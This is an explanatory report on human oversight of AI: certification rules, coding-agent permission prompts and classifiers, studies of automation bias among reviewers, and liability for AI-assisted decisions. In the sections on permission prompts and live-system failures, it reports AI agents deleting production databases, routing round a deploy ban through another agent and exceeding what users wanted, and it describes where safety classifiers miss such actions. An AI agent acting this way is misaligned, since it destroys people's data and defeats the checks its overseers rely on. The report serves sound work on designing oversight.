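Reverting a bad change does little good once it has brought down an aircraft, so aviation regulators want evidence before the software flies.

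The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the industry standard DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software meets the law, and it is the way developers usually choose. The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and developers must meet 30 of them "with independence". Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26 objectives, two of which require independence.

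Under DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer does it. A tool may also do an equivalent check. But if a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output, the developer must usually *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that it does what its specification requires. A language model would be difficult to qualify because it can give different answers to the same input, and nobody can write a complete specification of what it should notice. An AI can more easily help by suggesting possible problems for an engineer to confirm.

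A company applying for certification must certify that its design complies with the regulations. The FAA can examine the evidence itself or delegate the work, and some of its delegates are individual engineers who sign a form stating that they have found compliance. If a delegate approves carelessly, the FAA can withdraw the delegation.

IEC 62304, the corresponding standard for medical devices, divides software into classes A, B and C by the harm a failure could cause, with C covering death and serious injury. Test records must identify the tester, and the manufacturer must approve a request to change released software before making the change. But the standard generally allows programmers to test their own code, so it requires much less independence than DO-178C.

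European law also requires each medical device manufacturer to have access to a named, qualified "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person must make sure that the company has properly checked its devices before releasing them, but doesn't have to read the code.

### Who certifies a Linux contribution

Thousands of people contribute code to Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs most of the world's servers. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under an open-source licence. The project adopted this certification, called the Developer Certificate of Origin, in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code.

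The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. A person must review the AI's code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug may write and test a fix, but a person must send it. Contributors should name the AI in an "Assisted-by" line.

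The certificate is about liability, since even flawless code can belong to a contributor's former employer. A separate review by the kernel's maintainers is supposed to catch bugs, and it would be needed even if every contributor's paperwork were in order.

A person who signs off on AI-written code may not be able to verify what they are certifying. Someone who wrote a driver by hand knows whether they copied it, but someone who asked an AI for it can't easily tell whether the model reproduced code from its training data. By signing, they take responsibility for that risk even though they can do little to reduce it.

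It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's policy on AI code to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch. Sasha Levin offered to write the policy down but did not promise to enforce it. A contributor who hides the use of AI may well go unnoticed, but will still have signed off on the patch.

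### What happened to permission prompts

Coding agents write code and also run commands, which can delete files, change who has access to a system or send data elsewhere. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve such commands one at a time.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post put the figure at 93%. Most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

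A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its *classifier*, an AI that judges whether an action should go ahead. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
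|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers had little to lose, though, since they weren't working on their own projects. An engineer whose own customer records were at risk would probably look harder. Anthropic also built the classifier and benefits if people trust it. Still, the gap is so large that more motivated reviewers might not close it.

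Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. Some of those rejections will be requests for a different feature and have nothing to do with safety, but a plan gives people something they can judge. A user who can't tell whether an obscure command is dangerous may still know that the agent shouldn't be changing the billing system.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits to files within the project skip the classifier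 because people can review them through version control.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a separate agent review risky actions cut the number of stops for human approval roughly 200-fold. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay within a restricted environment and need no approval. The reviewing agent allows 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer alternative to four of those seven and asks the user about the other three.

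Users can take three questions seriously much more easily than 720, but they never see the dangerous actions that the reviewing agent wrongly allows. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since improved the classifier but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

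### Two failures on live systems

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* puts the outage at about 13 hours. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on.

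Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The Decoder reports that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

Amazon's new rule makes sense whichever account is right, because a colleague who asks why a live environment needs to be deleted can stop a bad decision by an engineer or an agent. But the rule applies to access, so its value will depend on how much an agent can do once someone has granted it access.

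PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental companies, suffered a worse loss in April 2026. A coding agent deleted its production database and backups, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). The founder said the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment and deleted a storage volume to fix a problem with its credentials. He was still working to restore service 30 hours later.

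PocketOS could have required a person to approve any deletion. Limiting the agent's access to the test environment and keeping a backup out of its reach would also have helped, because neither measure depends on someone reading an approval prompt carefully.

Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes an agent that investigates incidents but may not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another agent to push a fix, and a human approval step caught the request. Since then, Anthropic has limited what an agent can access and do, including through other agents, rather than relying on the agent's instructions alone.

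Separation of duties can also work between machines. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports that leading models acting alone broke live test databases 13 times. PostgresAI then split the work so that one AI proposed a change, another reviewed it and a conventional program carried it out. This blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. PostgresAI was testing its own design, and 13 harmful changes is a small sample. Letting one in 13 through would also be far too risky for a hospital's only copy of its patient records.

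### Approval and the ability to undo

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends giving agents more freedom where mistakes matter less. Combined with the card industry's guidance and the rules for auto mode, it suggests this pattern:

| Agent's action | Typical rule | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in a project | No approval | Yes, through version control |
| Deploy to a development environment | No approval | Usually, and customers aren't affected |
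| Deploy to production | A named release manager authorises it | Often, but customers may be affected first |
| Return production to an earlier version | A person approves the procedure in advance | Usually |
| Spend money | Limits on amount, frequency or merchant | Sometimes, through a refund |
| Grant someone access | An automated check blocks more access than the user asked for | The access, but not the copying of data in the meantime |
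| Delete production data | An automated check or a person | Only if a separate copy survives |

The harder a mistake is to undo, the more likely people are to require approval beforehand. This is sensible, because a later review can't bring back a deleted database. Requiring approval less often for actions that are easy to undo also keeps requests few enough for people to read.

One exception is when waiting for approval is dangerous. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that an AI may isolate a system under attack before anyone approves the action. Disconnecting a payment server for 20 minutes loses sales, but leaving it connected might let attackers steal thousands of customers' card details. The council warns that attackers might try to exploit this ability to cause outages, so the AI's access still needs limits.

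Whether an action can be reversed matters much less when approval is required for reasons of liability. Linux maintainers can revert a patch in minutes, but they still want a person's name on it. A company can correct false accounts, but investors may already have relied on them to buy shares, and the authorities will want to know who approved the change.

When an action needs approval because the agent might get it wrong, companies can often make the action reversible instead. Suppose a hosting provider keeps deleted databases for a week before erasing them. A customer whose agent deletes the wrong one has seven days to notice, and a missing production database is hard to overlook. The delay probably protects the customer better than another permission prompt, but it wouldn't help with data the agent had sent to a stranger.

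## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

On the capability ground, a human check is worth having only if it removes more errors than it adds. This depends on the *correction rate*, which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the *wrongful override rate*, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs removes 30 errors and adds 19, leaving 39. The benefit shrinks as the AI improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that they might wrongly override.

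Neither rate can be calculated from how often reviewers agree with the AI. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Utah's AI recommended, but nobody established which of those renewals were right. Measuring either rate requires cases with known answers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Physicians who got wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations.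 After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

Each wrong recommendation probably did more harm than that average suggests, because the average includes the three cases where both groups got sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points each. And not everyone saw them, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

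The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to measuring both rates. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy figures in the first two columns below are from Sánchez. The last column is a rough calculation of how each group would do overall on those 40 mammograms.

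| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The most experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions, while the least experienced corrected a fifth. All three groups also overrode about a fifth of the correct ones. The made-up AI was right on only 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%, but a hospital that accepted every suggestion without review would still have done better than the two less experienced groups and about as well as the most experienced one.

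Experiments like these may exaggerate the problem, because no patient was at risk and the advice was wrong far more often than a good product's would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy improved with AI assistance more often than it fell. It fell in 32 observations, and in 12 of these the pathologist had adopted the AI's error. That number is small mainly because the AI made few errors, but it is still a tenth of them, and the pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong as well.

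Evidence from real clinics is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the physicians probably weren't copying the AI's conclusions. But they may also have paid little attention to the assessments, in which case they wouldn't have benefited when the AI was right.

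### Would the AI do better alone?

Most trials of medical AI compare physicians who use it with physicians who don't. These trials help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI, but not whether to keep requiring a physician to approve its output.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but changing 23 right answers to wrong ones.

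This is a clear success for the AI as an assistant. But the published counts also imply how the AI did by itself, and the table treats each physician's final answer as the approved one:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The AI was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians corrected 34% of its errors and overrode 10% of its correct answers. Because the AI was usually right, they added more errors (67) than they removed (31). In 61 of those 67 decisions, the physician had started with a wrong answer and rejected the AI's correct one.

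The AI, built on the open model Llama-4 Scout, may have been trained on the test questions, since they came from public test sets. It wouldn't have that advantage in a clinic. On questions written from newer case reports, where it had to answer in its own words, its accuracy was only 62.2%.

Other trials had similar but less marked results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt it, so *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that compared its own assessment with the clinician's and discussed where they differed. In this trial of 70 clinicians, those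 using the system scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), not significantly different from the clinicians who used it. Better design narrowed the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but the trial gave no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI alone.

Radiologists sometimes give an AI's output less weight than it deserves. This is called *automation neglect*, and it is the opposite of automation bias. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, presented by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. Reviewers can therefore fail by trusting the AI too much or too little, and a hospital that teaches its staff to be more sceptical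 may lead them to reject more of the AI's correct findings as well as more of its mistakes.

The best-known summary of such experiments is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 of them. Most used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published a second meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers 420 papers on generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. Both measure differences in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium-sized effect.

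| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against whichever of the two is better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Newer studies, like older ones, find that people do better with AI than without it, but that the pair does worse than its stronger member. In the 2024 data, this depended heavily on which of them was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the pair beat the person by 0.46 where the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. A human check is therefore most likely to help while the AI is still weaker than the person.

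These averages are only a rough guide to any one job. The studies vary widely, only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a test of the AI alone, and in many of the experiments people were writing or solving problems with AI rather than approving its work. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, with limited human checking. However, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which likewise found that teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

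### Programmers and lawyers

There are fewer experiments in software. In the largest, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected one proposed revision, which was either correct or incorrect. Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the author as a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

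Programmers believe they treat AI's work differently from people's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If they were still uncertain after reviewing the code, 44% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19% for a person's.

Programmers appear less cautious. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that used AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may have commented less because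 the code was cleaner or because an AI reviewer had already pointed out the problems. Chen and Stratton found more comments per change at companies that adopted coding agents, so the decline may not be universal.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found weak evidence that reviewers let through more bugs in AI-labelled code than in other code. At a company that had told its engineers to double their output, engineers followed AI-labelled changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. But they also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they may have been busier. The data also couldn't link a fix to the change that caused the bug.

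The clearest figure for how often reviewers catch mistakes in software is still 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers rejected. It covers commands rather than code, and the published totals don't show how often the testers rejected safe commands. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue in code review among the subjects researchers still need to study, both in controlled experiments and in real teams.

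There seems to be no comparable experiment on lawyers. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, complains that courts require careful review of AI-assisted filings even though little research describes how often legal AI fails, how badly, or how easily a reader could tell. He found that the New York court system's rules on AI rely on training, checklists and human review whose accuracy nobody has measured.

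The closest evidence is a survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026). Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. Most students knew that submitting an invented case could put them in contempt of court, so experience may do more than the threat of punishment to make people check. But careful students are also more likely to notice invented cases, and self-ratings may be inaccurate.

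Testing lawyers would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give them the 1,300 excerpts that Liu and colleagues used to test AI citation checkers, along with some that contain no errors, and count the errors they catch.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. In an error of *commission*, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist agrees with the AI that a harmless scar is a tumour. In an error of *omission*, the reviewer fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to, as when a radiologist never looks at a corner of the image that the AI left unmarked.

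In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced people's failure to catch machines' mistakes to how they divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A reviewer with other work to do will sensibly spend less effort checking a machine that is nearly always right, so laziness is too simple an explanation. Checking less saves time on most cases but can do serious harm when the machine is wrong.

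Attention also fades during long periods of passive watching, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin cites Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021 (Htin, *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*). The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover the plane. Pilots have far more training in supervising automation than most people who approve AI outputs.

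Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases and a physician reviews 40 cases a day, the physician will see an average of one error per five-day week. A physician who approved everything unread would be right 99.5% of the time and might never hear about the errors. In experiments modelled on baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they get used to finding nothing and stop looking sooner. A trial in which half the AI's advice was wrong may therefore overestimate how often reviewers would correct a good AI's errors in daily use.

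Disagreeing with an AI also tends to take more work than agreeing. In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. To override the AI, the doctor must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. With a full waiting room, ordering the biopsy is easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding about complex code.

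Many designers hope to solve this by having the AI explain itself, but explanations can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In Chanda's experiment, the physicians judged whether the AI's sources supported its answer:

| Situation | The physician thought a source supported the AI | The physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the right answer | 77% | 34% |
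| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 35% | 92% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the sources were not randomly assigned, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues. Systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation of it.

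Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found that people gained more from AI in studies where it gave an explanation. Both results can be true, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average score, even if they also follow it when it is wrong. An explanation helps people catch errors only if it is easier to check than the answer itself. A link to the exact page of a guideline may be easier to check, but a coloured patch on an X-ray still leaves the radiologist judging the same shadow.

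### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who rarely does the work without AI may also become worse at it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study covered 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before or the three months after the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

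Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it persisted after adjustment for age and sex.

The study was observational, so something besides AI may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Busier clinics or patients who differed in ways other than age and sex could also have caused it. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

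Other colonoscopy studies had different results. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls results from Okumura and colleagues a reassuring sign about long-term use. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with the AI later performed better in their own colonoscopies than doctors trained without it, though the study followed only six doctors. An AI that points out growths may teach beginners what to look for while making experts less watchful. There is too little evidence to say how common either effect is.

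If skills do decline, human review becomes less useful for catching what the AI misses, which is where it matters most. Suppose an AI finds 900 of 1,000 growths and a doctor, looking independently, finds 70 of the 100 it missed. If the doctor's own detection falls by a fifth, they find 56, and the number missed by both rises from 30 to 44. The AI's results would look as good as before, and so would the doctor's results on the cases the AI flags.

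This problem can also go unnoticed for years while experts who trained before AI are still reviewing its work. Today's senior radiologists learned by reading thousands of scans unaided, and Dratsch's results suggest that this experience roughly doubles a reader's chance of catching a wrong suggestion. Hospitals that let AI do the routine reading, and law firms whose junior lawyers no longer do their own research, will need another way for junior staff to gain that kind of experience.

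### Does requiring oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in a 2022 paper that policies requiring people to oversee these algorithms rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job. If they can't, he says, the requirement does harm, because it reassures the public about an algorithm that the agency should never have adopted and gives the agency someone else to blame. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that these policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

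Michigan promised to have a person review every accusation of benefit fraud, even though human reviewers had already missed many false accusations. The danger was that an agency relying on this promise might never ask whether it should be using the software at all.

Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they propose. The public could then review the agency's case. Toro-Tobon makes a related complaint about medicine. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, which leaves doctors guaranteeing the safety of systems they didn't build and often can't inspect.

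The main reply is that review fails because organisations design it badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act and want to do the job properly. A physician who can't see the patients' charts, for example, fails the second condition.

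Htin would make this a legal duty, so that a company could be negligent if it put a person in charge of an AI without designing the job around what people can do. For example, a court might have judges record their reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score, then reconcile the two if they differ.

Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to. He asks for evidence that a form of oversight works, and they believe that some forms do. But if neither side has tested a particular design, Green has the stronger argument, because the people the algorithm affects will suffer if his critics are wrong.

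### Which designs improve review?

The most popular idea is for reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. When Everett and colleagues tested this, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies also found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

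These results don't quite settle whether an independent view helps reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Everett's AI was better than the clinicians on average, so anything that made them follow it would have raised their scores. An independent view should help most when the AI is wrong, but the trial planted no errors. The physicians in Chanda's experiment answered first but still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the AI contradicted them and was wrong. Their correction rate was well above the one Dratsch found among inexperienced radiologists, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

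In the study by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggest that the answers influenced its analysis anyway, a fault that a hospital could easily miss. A second opinion is much less useful when whoever gives it has already seen the first, so the software should keep the clinician's answer from the AI until both have finished.

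Giving people *fewer, harder cases* has somewhat better support. Rajpurkar found that AI helped most when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, and that uncertain AI advice did harm. He proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but caution that other features of those studies could be the cause. Sweden's MASAI trial comes closest to a large test in practice. It reserved a second radiologist for the highest-risk mammograms without losing accuracy.

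Reviewers may prefer targeted checks to checking everything. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave people who knew the subject 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's known weaknesses or checking borderline grades. The researchers recorded how participants felt about these approaches but did not measure how many errors they caught.

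Reviewers would never see the AI's confident errors, though, unless they also checked a small random sample of the cases it handled alone, as with unread code.

A *minimum time* per case would stop the worst rubber-stamping, such as approving a file in a second or two, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself. Clinicians in Everett's trial took 10 or 11 minutes per case, and physicians in the Pakistani trial had over 12, which is more than many real reviewers can expect. Those in the Pakistani trial still followed a good deal of bad advice. None of these trials compared different time limits, so they can't show how much time a reviewer needs. Reviewers could also meet a minimum by waiting with the file open.

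*Planted errors* are the most promising way to keep reviewers alert. Airport software already inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener of the fake. A hospital could slip a known wrong result into a radiologist's queue and withdraw it before it reached a patient. Reviewers would then see errors more often and learn at once when they had missed one. The Indian students' answers hint that encountering an error teaches people to check, and the Pakistani trial suggests that a course about AI's weaknesses isn't enough. However, none of the experiments on AI review described here tested whether regular planted errors raise the correction rate over months of work.

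Few organisations now measure how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital could do so by giving reviewers some cases in which it knows the AI is wrong. But a reviewer who knows about the test could pass it by rejecting anything faintly suspicious, so the hospital should also include cases in which it knows the AI is right and count how many of those the reviewer wrongly rejects.

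## Who answers for harm when a person has signed off?

Human sign-off can give an injured person someone to sue even when the reviewer missed the AI's mistake. At present, injured people usually sue the professional or their employer, and the professional's approval often helps protect the company that made the AI. The EU is about to remove much of that protection for new products.

### One missed cancer and three possible defendants

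Suppose an AI marks a chest scan as normal although it shows a small tumour. A radiologist approves the report, and the cancer spreads before anyone notices.

The patient can sue the radiologist for *negligence*. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the US and Germany, the patient must generally prove that the radiologist owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. The *standard of care* is roughly what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. American juries decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts rely mostly on independent experts they appoint.

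A miss is not always negligent, because competent radiologists overlook some tumours. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* warns that juries find this hard to accept, since a tumour looks obvious once pointed out. A negligence claim can also fail on causation if the cancer had already spread by the time of the scan.

The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of radiologists it employs, though many American radiologists are contractors. It can also be negligent itself. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that has its physicians merely check an AI's output, then gives them more patients because checking is quicker. The paper warns that a physician may take some of the blame for a workflow the hospital designed.

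Lawyers sometimes judge such a workflow with the Learned Hand formula, though courts rarely have exact figures to put into it. Under the formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. For example, if an extra minute per scan costs €3 and prevents one €200,000 injury in every 10,000 scans, it prevents an average of €20 of harm per scan, so the hospital would be negligent to skip it.

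The patient could also sue the developer for selling a defective product, but the radiologist's approval makes this harder because the developer can argue that the radiologist made the final decision. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* described courts in 2020 as reluctant to hold developers liable for this reason. Under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a medical device can also generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their physician.

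How much each defendant may have to pay also depends on how the court divides the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains two common rules. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If the patient's loss is €500,000 and the developer is 20% at fault, the developer pays €100,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the full €500,000 from either defendant, which helps if the other has no money.

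### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product. The manufacturer is liable even if it took all reasonable care, so the patient has to prove only a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

Proving that an AI is defective would still be difficult for a patient who can't examine it. The Directive helps in several ways:

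- If the patient has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
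- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what it presumes is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The radiologist's approval no longer reduces what the developer owes the patient. If a defect in the AI and the radiologist's carelessness both caused the injury, the patient can collect the whole €500,000 from the developer. The developer may then try to recover part of it from the radiologist or hospital under national law. Developers can't limit this liability by contract, so a cap like the $200 one in Doctronic's terms of service wouldn't limit such a claim.

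However, an AI's error does not prove that the AI is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a developer states that its AI finds 95% of tumours, and it does, a patient whose tumour it missed may lose their case. The developer can also argue that people should expect less of software sold to assist a radiologist than of software sold to work alone. The patient can reply that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give that argument.

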